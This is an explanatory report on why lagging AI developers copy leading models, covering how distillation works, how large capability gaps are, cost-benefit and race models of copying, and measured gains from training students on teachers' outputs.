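# Why Lagging AI Developers Copy Leading Models: Theft, Distillation and the Strength of the Incentive

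## What does it mean to copy a rival's AI model?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly calculating which word or fragment of a word should come next. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are leading developers, meaning that their best models are among the most capable. A lagging developer is a company whose best model is months or more behind the leader's. Examples include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Alibaba in China, and Mistral in France.

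Lagging AI companies all do their own research, but they can also catch up by taking something from a leader. This copying ranges from collecting a model's answers, which any paying customer can get, to breaking into a rival's servers. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused several Chinese companies of collecting answers on a large scale, in violation of the terms of service. An American laggard could use the same technique on a Chinese leader.

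### From raw text to a finished model

In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, developers feed it an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and have it predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion weights, which together hold whatever the model has learned. After pretraining, a model can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions.

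Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer collects example requests with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. People used to write most of these examples, but other models now generate many of them. A rival's outputs are easiest to bring in at this stage.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, a checking program or a second model grades each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. This stage gives models that write out long working before they answer much of their skill in mathematics and programming. It is also harder to copy. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, and that these have to come from the model being trained. A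 rival's model can still grade them.

Training produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run the model, alter it or train it further. Some developers publish the file, which makes the model open-weight. Closed developers keep it on their own servers and sell access through an app or an API, a paid interface that lets a customer's software send requests. An API customer sends text and gets text back, but does not see the weights, the training data or the code, and usually does not see the full set of probabilities behind each word. Many providers also hide or summarise the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that comes before the answer.

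### Outputs, weights and secrets

Under that arrangement, a laggard can try to obtain three things. Outputs are the most exposed, because the leader sells them. A laggard can use them for distillation, which means training its own model (the student) on the outputs of the leader's model (the teacher). The student inherits some of the teacher's behaviour but has its own weights, and its developer still needs a pretrained model to start from.

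Weights are the model itself. A company that copied them without permission would immediately have the full ability of the leader's model without training a student model, but it would not necessarily know how to build the next one.

For that it would want the training secrets: the code, the algorithms, and the recipes for choosing and mixing data. These secrets leak in many ways, most of them legal. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists researchers who gossip, researchers who change employers, and outsiders who rebuild a method from public hints. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies produced their own within months. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps a lot. People also call it "copying" when a rival's employee leaves with its source code, but that is legally very different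 and far more blameworthy.

### Two meanings of distillation

The meaning of "distillation" has shifted, and arguments about it often go wrong as a result. The technical sense comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, in which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to transfer what a large network had learned to a smaller one. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) describes the method as similar in principle to earlier work by Bucilă and colleagues on compressing models.

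The method starts from the fact that a network does not produce a bare answer. It produces a score for every possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score for answer i, the probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all the possible answers and T, the "temperature", is normally 1. Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is", and gives Canberra 90%, Sydney just under 10% and Tuesday 0.01%. The correct answer alone would teach a student one fact. The full list also carries the information that Sydney is a reasonable mistake and Tuesday an absurd one. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) gives the general intuition: a network's knowledge lies in its weights, but its output probabilities encode that knowledge too.

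Much of the useful detail is in very small probabilities, which have little effect on the student's training. Raising the temperature makes them larger. At T = 4, the three figures in the example become roughly 60%, 34% and 6%. Hinton and his co-authors train the student, at the same raised temperature, to match these softened probabilities. They also train it, with less weight, to predict the true answer at ordinary temperature. The training signal from the softened probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/T², so they multiply it by T² to keep the two objectives in balance.

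An API customer generally cannot do any of this, because the provider does not share the probabilities. In the cruder method that people now call distillation, the laggard sends many requests to the teacher, keeps the good replies and fine-tunes its student to reproduce them. For each token, the laggard learns which one the teacher produced but nothing about the thousands of alternatives. Interconnects prefers to call this "synthetic data", and Epoch AI also considers "distillation" inaccurate, but the looser usage has prevailed.

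Distillation is crude, but it can transfer real ability, more in some subjects than in others. Lambert reports many cases in which a particular teacher model's outputs unexpectedly made the student model worse, and he regards fitting such data into a training pipeline as a research problem. Reasoning traces are especially desirable because they contain the steps to an answer as well as the answer. Lambert suspects that Google stopped showing its Gemini models' traces because it feared distillation.

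### Where permission comes in

Developers routinely distil their own models. OpenAI's "mini" models are cheaper versions distilled from its larger ones, and Lambert attributes much of the strength of an earlier Claude Sonnet, for a while Anthropic's best model, to distillation from unfinished versions of the larger Claude Opus. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" in the same post in which it accuses three Chinese companies.

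Open-weight models are a second permitted source, within the terms of each licence. Anyone who runs such a model can read its output probabilities, which makes the strict 2015 method possible again. The standard example of text-based distillation is DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek used its outputs to train a family of smaller student models based on Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models.

Providers of closed models, by contrast, have for years had terms of service that bar customers from using outputs to build competing models. They have applied this contractual ban unevenly. Lambert recalls that American academics and open-model builders worried about it in 2022 and 2023, that the worry faded during 2024, and that no provider acted against the smaller builders. Anthropic also restricts access by region, so a company in an excluded country breaks one rule by opening an account and another by training a competing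 model on the outputs.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank that wants the United States to keep its lead in AI, draws a similar line. Its paper *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* says that "the key distinction is authorization" and objects to systematic extraction by deception or by getting around access controls. Illicit distillation, then, means large-scale distillation from a rival's model without permission, usually through false accounts or through intermediaries that resell access and hide who is using it.

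That definition is imprecise. A developer may use a rival's model only to clean up or reformat text it already owns, and Lambert thinks most distillation is of this fairly benign kind. He also says that training on synthetic data from any model one does not own is arguably distillation. By that standard, much of the industry distills, and the accused companies differ in scale, concealment and the rules they agreed to.

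### How far behind the laggards are

The incentive to copy depends on the size of the capability gap, the distance between a laggard's best model and the leader's. The most useful measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score at the end, but any one benchmark is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones. The index joins many of them together, 41 in the version that Epoch AI describes. The underlying method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places models and benchmarks on one scale:

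expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and k sets how sharply scores rise as capability grows. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score about half marks. A computer fits all these values together from the available results, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, provided other models' scores link them.

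Epoch AI likens the result to an IQ score. The zero point and units are arbitrary, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Google DeepMind, itself a leading developer, funded the paper behind the index, and some DeepMind researchers helped write it, but Epoch owns and runs the index independently.

Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, according to an Epoch AI analysis with data up to December 2025. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months and 8 points between January and late May 2026.

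The two averages don't show that the lag fell from seven months to four, because they cover different models and different periods. The four-month figure, for open-weight models, also relies on a lenient test, in which an open model has caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch had earlier measured a three-month lag for open models, so that gap had, if anything, widened a little.

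Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. SCSP compares its index score of 158 with 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released five weeks earlier. Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September were slightly lower, at 157.3 and 162.5, and their margins of error just overlap. Epoch calculates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so a five-point gap represents a little over four months of progress. The release dates show a similar gap, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored above K3, came out on 5 March.

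The top models have changed since then. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. By November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) placed two newer American models at the top.

Other measures give different gaps. K3 beat Fable 5 in a test of front-end coding, the building of what users see on a web page, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), though the headline claims more than that result shows. On a separate composite index, K3 scored 57 and Fable 5 scored 60, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the national gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

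In hacking tests, however, K3 lagged behind the strongest American models. British and American government testers had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the American models averaged 28.5.

CAISI, the American half of that partnership, had also judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind in April. The choice of model explains a good part of the difference between that estimate and Epoch's four months. On Epoch's own index, V4 Pro scored 149, just under the level GPT-5 had set eight and a half months earlier, while a Moonshot model released the same week scored higher.

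Epoch suspects that its figures understate how far lagging developers are behind. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones, and leading developers do not always release their strongest models. A reasonable estimate for 2026 is a gap of four to eight months in general ability, with wider gaps in some specialised skills.

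The gap in computing power is far larger. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, combined, and Epoch AI reports a still wider margin for OpenAI. The ratio doesn't necessarily apply to other Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, which runs its own cloud business. The gap is smaller for single training runs. Epoch estimates that training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for GPT-5, a figure it labels speculative, and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. By these estimates, DeepSeek reached nearly the same index score with about a seventh of the computation. Better algorithms, published research and distillation could each account for some of that saving, but the totals don't show how much each contributed. Developers, including MiniMax and Zhipu, spend more of their computing budgets on experiments to find out what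 works than on the final training run.

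## When does copying pay better than independent development?

Those experiments are the largest cost that a copier can hope to skip. A laggard that already knows which methods work can go almost straight to its final training run, and one that trains on a leader's answers needs to write or buy fewer of its own. In return it risks punishment, and it comes to rely on a competitor. Copying pays when

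M + tV > pF + D

Here M is the money that copying saves, t is the number of months it saves and V is what each month is worth to the company. On the other side, p is the chance of punishment, F is the loss if the company is punished (fines, sanctions, lost customers) and D is the expected cost of depending on the rival. In the formula, a 10% chance of losing $1 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $100 million, but a cautious company would want a larger gain before taking the risk.

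### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A lagging company can develop a new model independently for $500 million in 12 months, or copy a leading model for $300 million in eight months. Each month without the new model loses the company $40 million in sales. Copying therefore saves $200 million in development costs and avoids $160 million in lost sales, for a total gain of $360 million.

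Ignoring dependence, if the chance of punishment is 30%, the penalty has to exceed $1.2 billion to deter the company, because 30% of $1.2 billion is $360 million. If the chance is 5%, the penalty has to exceed $7.2 billion, which is more than 14 times the cost of independent development and more than many laggards could pay. Raising a fine beyond the value of everything a company owns adds no deterrence, so a heavy penalty is a poor substitute for a reasonable chance of punishment.

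Dependence on the leader lowers both thresholds. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the leader cuts off the copier's access partway through, and that recovering would take five months and another $100 million. Including the delay, the loss would be $300 million, so the expected cost of $120 million reduces the gain from copying to $240 million.

| Expected cost of dependence | Remaining gain from copying | Penalty that deters at a 30% chance | Penalty that deters at a 5% chance |
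|---|---|---|---|
| None | $360 million | Over $1.2 billion | Over $7.2 billion |
| $120 million | $240 million | Over $800 million | Over $4.8 billion |
| $240 million | $120 million | Over $400 million | Over $2.4 billion |
| $360 million | None | Any | Any |

The sums at stake for real laggards can be smaller. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used stock-market filings to show that MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development over four quarters, and Zhipu AI $216 million over a year. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of the total at MiniMax and 12.3% at Zhipu, so even perfect knowledge of what works could have saved the two companies at most the rest, about $109 million and $189 million. For companies of this size, saving months may matter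 more than saving money.

Denain and Wu also reasoned that a company that learns from the leaders should need fewer experiments, and so should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's share fits this prediction, at more than twice OpenAI's 9.6%, but it drops to about 12% without the company's Hailuo video models. Zhipu's share hardly fits. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. A laggard might also spend whatever it saves on more experiments, which would leave the share unchanged.

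### What imitation costs in other industries

*Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) examined the legal imitation of 48 new products from American makers of chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating companies provided estimates for the other 14. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original development and took about 70% as long. The worked example's figures, 60% and 67%, are close to these averages.

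Imitation costs varied widely around the average. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reports that the imitator's cost was below 40% or above 90% of the innovator's for about half of the products, and that expensive imitations also tended to be slow. In the worked example, an imitator that needed 40% of the innovator's money and time would gain $588 million, while one that needed 90% of the money and saved no time would gain only $50 million. A 30% chance of a $1 billion penalty has an expected cost of $300 million, which would deter the slow imitator but still leave the fast one with an expected gain of $288 million.

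For about one product in seven, imitation was no cheaper than innovation, often because the innovator had know-how that patents don't disclose, gained from experience with related products and processes. Patents protected innovators less than many people assume. They added a median of 11% to the cost of imitation, and rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

These ratios apply only loosely to AI. They include the costs of factories and of launching a product, and they leave out theft and breach of contract. An AI copier needs chips but no new factory, and it faces the same problem with know-how.

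### What raises or lowers the gain

Copying is more valuable when chips are scarce. American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy, so some of them have more money than they can spend on computing. Generating training data takes a lot of computing, and a laggard that buys a leader's answers is in effect using the leader's chips. Lambert, in Interconnects, calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute" and thinks getting access to a banned model is far easier than smuggling in and setting up tens of thousands of chips. An API also charges by use, while a large cluster of chips requires a large upfront investment.

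The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that urges the government to act against distillation, infers the size of the benefit from the behaviour of the accused companies. They are capable firms in a cutthroat market, and CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues that their campaigns would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they did not pay. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the benefit is large, because a cheap campaign is worth trying even for a modest expected benefit. An analysis in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, notes that outsiders can hardly measure the benefit, and that it probably varies with the skill the copier wants and the copier's own competence.

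A laggard that is short of good training data also has more to gain from copying. Interconnected, a blog unrelated to Lambert's Interconnects, made this argument after its author visited most of the leading Chinese developers. Independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax struggle to get good data, while the AI teams inside Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can draw on their parent companies' other businesses. China also has no real equivalent of the American firms that pay professionals to write and grade training examples.

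CNAS takes the lack of such an industry as a sign that Chinese developers may depend on distillation. Interconnected, however, argues that a data industry has low barriers to entry, so demand would soon create one, and that losing access to American models would be "a temporary setback" for the companies that rely on them. If that is right, D is small, so copying is more attractive and cutting it off does less lasting damage.

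The value of gaining a month on the leader depends on how the market is split between first and second place. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, and its equations include the market share that goes to whoever comes second. When that share is close to zero, the months that decide who comes first are very valuable, but copying pays only if it can put the laggard in front. A company that uses copying to cut its lag from 12 months to four still comes second and gets almost nothing.

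Epoch AI considers original innovation the only way to overtake a leader and copying mainly a way to catch up, though a company that has caught up can more easily get ahead later. Close rivals should therefore have a stronger incentive to copy than distant ones do in a winner-takes-most market. In a market that rewards second and third place, even a distant laggard gains from every month it saves by copying.

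An open-weight developer that competes on price can succeed with a model that is merely good enough, and each dollar of research it avoids by copying lets it charge less. It also keeps little of any lead it gains, because rivals can distil from its models in turn. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They conclude that developers open their models mostly for longer-term reasons. Developers who have to wait for their return have good reason to keep their current costs down.

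A copier outside the reach of courts in the leader's country faces a lower p. An American judgment has little effect on a company with no assets, customers or investors in the United States, but matters more to one that hopes to sell there. In the worked example, a fall in p from 30% to 5% makes the necessary penalty six times as large.

### A wider gap is worth more and harder to use

The further behind a company is, the more months copying could save it, but the less able it may be to use what it copies. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. For example, they cite an experiment in which students who already knew one programming language learned another much more effectively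 than beginners did.

Their model of a firm's technical knowledge amounts to this:

new knowledge = own research + absorptive capacity × (rivals' leaked findings + outside science)

A firm's absorptive capacity, its ability to use outside knowledge, grows with its own research. A firm therefore cannot replace its researchers with a rival's results, because it needs researchers to make sense of those results. In the extreme case, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout", a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never again be able to use new information from it. The firm no longer notices signs that it should resume investing, and resuming costs more the longer it waits.

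Cohen and Levinthal expect a firm's own research to matter most where knowledge is complex, the field moves fast, findings build on earlier ones, and much of the method is unwritten. Frontier AI has all of these features. Their evidence is indirect. They had no measure of absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to use outside knowledge, so they studied the research budgets of 1,719 business units in American manufacturing between 1975 and 1977. As their theory predicts, firms tended to spend more on research where progress relied on basic science, which is harder to put to use than applied science.

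Experience with distillation points the same way. Lambert's examples of students that got worse after training on a teacher's outputs are failures of absorption.

A made-up formula shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a laggard that is g months behind can use a share 1 − g/24 of what it copies. Its useful gain is then g × (1 − g/24) months. That is 4.5 months for a company 6 months behind, 6 months for one 12 months behind, 4.5 months for one 18 months behind, and nothing for one two years behind. Nobody knows the true shape of this curve for AI, but if absorptive capacity matters at all, the companies with the most to gain are somewhere between the closest and the most distant.

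The limit would only partly apply to stolen weights, because they are ready to run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

### Race models with and without copying

The inequality treats the leader's behavior as fixed, but in a formal race model each side's best choice depends on the other's. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work. Two co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

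Each state either races or pauses. If both make the same choice, the Frontrunner's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the capability gap and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. Two equal rivals have a 50% chance each. When σ is small, a slight lead almost guarantees victory, and when σ is large, the odds drift back towards even.

A state that races while the other pauses develops AI faster but less safely. Its odds of winning rise by a factor of e^((1−s)/σ), where s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues set s at 0.85, which means a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins. The payoff is 1 for a safe win and 1 − W for a safe loss, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C in a catastrophe.

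With a gap of 0.2, an uncertainty of 0.1 and a prize that goes entirely to the winner (W = 1), the Frontrunner wins 88% of the time and the Laggard 12% if both states pause. By racing alone, the Laggard raises its chance to 38%. Under the formulas, the Laggard races if a catastrophe would do it less harm than about 3.6 times the value of a safe win. The Frontrunner prefers to pause, even against a racing Laggard, if a catastrophe would do it more harm than about 1.4 times that value. Between these two thresholds only the Laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

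The Laggard in this model can improve its chances only by taking more risk. The model represents knowledge that spills over from the winner only as a benefit to the loser, in the form of a lower W, and this has no effect on who wins. An option to copy, by contrast, would shrink Δ.

Suppose copying halved the gap to 0.1. With both states pausing, the Laggard's chance of winning would rise from 12% to 27% with no loss of safety. If a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the narrower gap also makes the Frontrunner race instead of pause, because it can no longer risk giving the Laggard a head start. A model without copying can therefore mispredict both the leader's and the laggard's behaviour. Each state in the model also chooses only once, whereas a real copier can start, stop and switch teacher models as the leader responds.

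Some models do include spillovers. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), an established developer's openness lowers a new entrant's costs, but the established developer decides how open to be, so the model covers sharing and leaves out taking. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, comes closer to the problem. His follower advances in two ways at once:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

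The second term is diffusion, the flow of knowledge from the leader to the follower. Each month it closes a share δ of the remaining gap. In Gan's main calibration, δ is 10.6%, and diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

That 81% is calculated from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured it. Gan took two figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The follower starts six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up takes longer than the initial lag because diffusion weakens as the gap closes and there is less left to learn. In a simplified version of the model, a starting lag of four months raises diffusion's share to 94%, and a lag of eight months lowers it to 58%.

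If the leader keeps moving, the simplified version predicts that the gap will settle at

(leader's speed − follower's own research speed) / δ

Faster diffusion makes this gap smaller but never removes it. The follower overtakes the leader only if its own research advances faster than the leader does, which agrees with Epoch AI's view that copying helps a company catch up. The steady lag between American and Chinese models is consistent with this result, but it could also occur if the two groups of companies improved at the same rate without copying each other, so the lag alone is weak evidence of diffusion.

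Gan's model also gives a rough estimate of how much restricting the spread of knowledge would delay a follower. Halving diffusion lengthens the 12-month catch-up time by 2.9 months, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it by 1.5 months. Diffusion here includes every route by which knowledge spreads, so stopping only distillation would cause a shorter delay.

In this model, the follower benefits from diffusion automatically, without spending anything or risking punishment, and diffusion speeds up as the gap widens. This last assumption conflicts with absorptive capacity. A follower with no researchers would still close 10.6% of its gap with a stationary leader every month, which Cohen and Levinthal would consider impossible in a difficult field. The disagreement makes little practical difference for a laggard that is only a few months behind and has a strong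 research team, but Gan's equation probably overstates what copying can do for a company or country starting from far behind.

### What copying does to the leader's investment

Copying also affects whether the leader does the research. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a leader spends $500 million on a new model and earns an extra $60 million for each month in which no rival matches it. With a 12-month lead, it earns an extra $720 million, for a profit of $220 million. If the leader expects copying to cut its lead to eight months, it would not build the model, because it would earn only $480 million and lose $20 million.

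In Mansfield's summary, the economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a firm may have little or no reason to innovate if others can imitate the result for much less than it cost. AI developers are exposed to this problem because so much of their spending goes on research, which Epoch AI names as the main reason they are not yet profitable. A copier that avoids some of that spending can charge prices too low for the leader to recover its research costs. CNAS believes that a leader loses more by enabling a competitor than it earns from the competitor's API fees.

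*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) analyzes the limiting case, in which every developer publishes its findings immediately and all work from the same frontier. No developer can gain a lead by doing research faster, so they all slow to the pace they would have chosen under a common rule. The model assumes that faster development raises the risk of catastrophe, so the slowdown is partly a benefit.

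Mansfield observes that firms routinely launch products that rivals can imitate for about two-thirds of the original cost, mostly because they expect to profit anyway. In a study of 17 industrial innovations, he and his co-workers found a median annual return of 56% for society and 25% for the innovating firm. More than half of the return went to others, but the firm's share was still attractive.

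Cohen and Levinthal argue that leaks can increase research. When a firm can use more of its rivals' findings, it gains more from having researchers who know how to use them. In two of the four industries they examined separately, chemicals and electrical equipment, research spending was higher where more knowledge leaked, although the result fell just short of statistical significance under one of their methods. Leaks therefore give laggards a reason to hire researchers as well as to copy. Leaders can benefit too, by studying the weights and methods that many laggards publish.

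The encouraging effect is strongest where a rival's progress does a firm little harm. In AI, a handful of companies sell similar products to the same customers, so a rival's progress does them more harm, and copying probably discourages frontier research on balance. Research would fall most on skills that a rival can learn from a model's answers. A leader that expects rivals to copy those skills within months has more reason to spend on data centres, which can't be copied through an API.

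## How much ability does distillation transfer?

Researchers can measure what a student learns from a teacher by testing the student before and after training it on the teacher's answers. The gains are large in mathematics and programming and uneven elsewhere. They also depend on many small choices that a copier has to work out through its own experiments.

### How answers become a better student

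Distillation starts with a supply of tasks, such as exam questions, problems from programming forums or software bugs to fix. The choice of tasks makes a big difference. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), an academic project that publishes its data and methods, compared 27 sources of programming questions. The project had the same teacher, DeepSeek's R1, answer 31,600 questions from each source, then trained a separate copy of the same small student model on each set of answers. The student trained on one of the best sources scored an average of 27.5 on programming tests, while the student trained on a poor source scored 7.

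The developer sends the tasks to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the reasoning traces if it can get them. It can also ask each question many times. Guha and colleagues made their data at least 16 times larger this way, and the larger sets produced much better students.

Guha and colleagues got good results by filtering for questions that a model had labelled as difficult or had answered at length. They also tried many ways of filtering out bad answers, but none made a significant difference, perhaps because a wrong answer can still contain a lot of useful reasoning.

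In fine-tuning, the student sees the question and the beginning of the teacher's reply, and predicts the next token. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is token number t in the teacher's reply and p is the probability that the student gave it. The loss is zero only if the student would certainly have written the same reply. Nothing in the formula rewards the student for being right, only for agreeing with the teacher.

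The student then usually goes through reinforcement learning, in which it practises on tasks itself. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert describes the fine-tuned student as the start of a long process. Its developer still has to generate and filter more data, then do extensive reinforcement learning, before the model comes anywhere near Kimi K3.

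The same process works for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by operating other software. Each training example is a full record of the teacher's commands and their results. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared 95 ways of producing tasks for such records. Depending on the method, the student could fix between 0 and 32 of 100 software bugs. Each trial took 160 hours of chip time, so the whole comparison took about 15,000 hours. Most companies could afford that, but a copier can't avoid the need for such a comparison by collecting more of the teacher's answers.

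### The teacher as grader, cleaner and task writer

Besides supplying answers to copy, a leader's model can help train a rival's model by grading its attempts, cleaning up data, or writing new tasks with solutions and tests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese developers of illicit distillation and describes all of these uses. According to Anthropic, one developer had Claude rebuild the software environments behind its own customers' coding sessions, and another made more than three million requests in ten days, mostly to clean up outputs it had already collected.

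Lambert doubts that grading helps much, because he considers graders messy in reinforcement learning and the strongest models too expensive to use as graders. Using a model to write tasks may be more valuable. Lambert thinks finding good prompts is now often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning set, especially prompts that come with a carefully designed environment for the model to practise in.

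### From copying style to copying skill

In the best-known early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters thought the models' answers were competitive with ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the training data didn't cover well. They had learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style but hadn't gained its knowledge. The study concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models than from imitating proprietary ones.

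Base models did get better, and in January 2025 DeepSeek's Qwen2.5 student models showed how much reasoning traces could add. DeepSeek trained them on about 800,000 examples written by R1, which Epoch AI puts at around 4 billion tokens, some 27 times the largest set in the 2023 study. In the table below, AIME is a hard American mathematics competition for school students, MATH is a collection of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

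| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student reached 91% of its teacher's AIME score, and the smallest reached 36%. On GPQA, the smallest student did little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

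Epoch AI says these students were trained with the strict 2015 method, in which the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities. But Guha and colleagues describe ordinary fine-tuning on questions, traces and answers, with no reinforcement learning. This matters for illicit distillation because an API customer who could get the traces could do the same.

The final scores overstate what the students learned from R1, since they could already do some of the problems. A fairer measure is the share of the gap that training closed:

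share closed = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

In Guha and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model with no distillation scored 15% on AIME and about 71% on MATH. From those starting points, DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight student closed roughly 60% of the gap to its teacher on AIME and 80% on MATH. These figures are approximate because DeepSeek started with a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics and ran its tests differently. Differences in testing alone can change scores a lot. For example, Guha and colleagues measured the same student at 33% on GPQA, against 49% in the table.

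A better recipe can get much more out of a student of the same size. The OpenThoughts project traces its own progress through four 7-billion students, beginning with one that learned from 17,000 examples:

| Examples in the training set | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| 17,000 | 14.3% |
| 114,000 | 29.3% |
| 1 million | 60.7% |
| 1.2 million | 69.0% |

The last of these beat DeepSeek's own 7-billion student by an average of 12.4 points across 12 tests. But on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects, it scored 10.2%, slightly below the original Qwen model's 12.7%. A weaker form of the 2023 finding therefore still holds: students improve mainly at the kinds of tasks in their training data.

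Distillation also produces large gains on agent tasks. Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 100,000 records, and its average on seven agent tests rose from 22.8% to 44.8%. On SWE-Bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real bugs in published software, its score rose from 29.1% to 54%. It gained 41 points on a test of medical record-keeping tasks not used during development, so some of the skill carried over to new tasks. On Aider Polyglot, a programming test in several languages, it gained only 3.5 points.

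These experiments mostly used open-weight teachers with visible traces. Students should learn less from the summaries that closed providers usually show instead. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a student with 3 billion weights on outputs from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The student improved a lot on grade-school word problems but only a little on MATH. Summaries therefore weaken distillation without stopping it, though a student that small might have struggled with the harder problems regardless of its training data.

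### How much computing distillation saves

For a laggard that is short of chips, the useful question is how much computing it would have needed to reach the same level without a teacher:

saving = computing needed without distillation / computing needed with it

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that the saving could be several-fold, but described its evidence as patchy and only weakly supporting that figure.

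On GPQA, the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained by distillation matched models pretrained with several times as much compute, and on MATH they matched models pretrained with at least a hundred times as much. Epoch finds the difference between the two results suspicious, because a single benchmark can make distillation look far more effective than it is.

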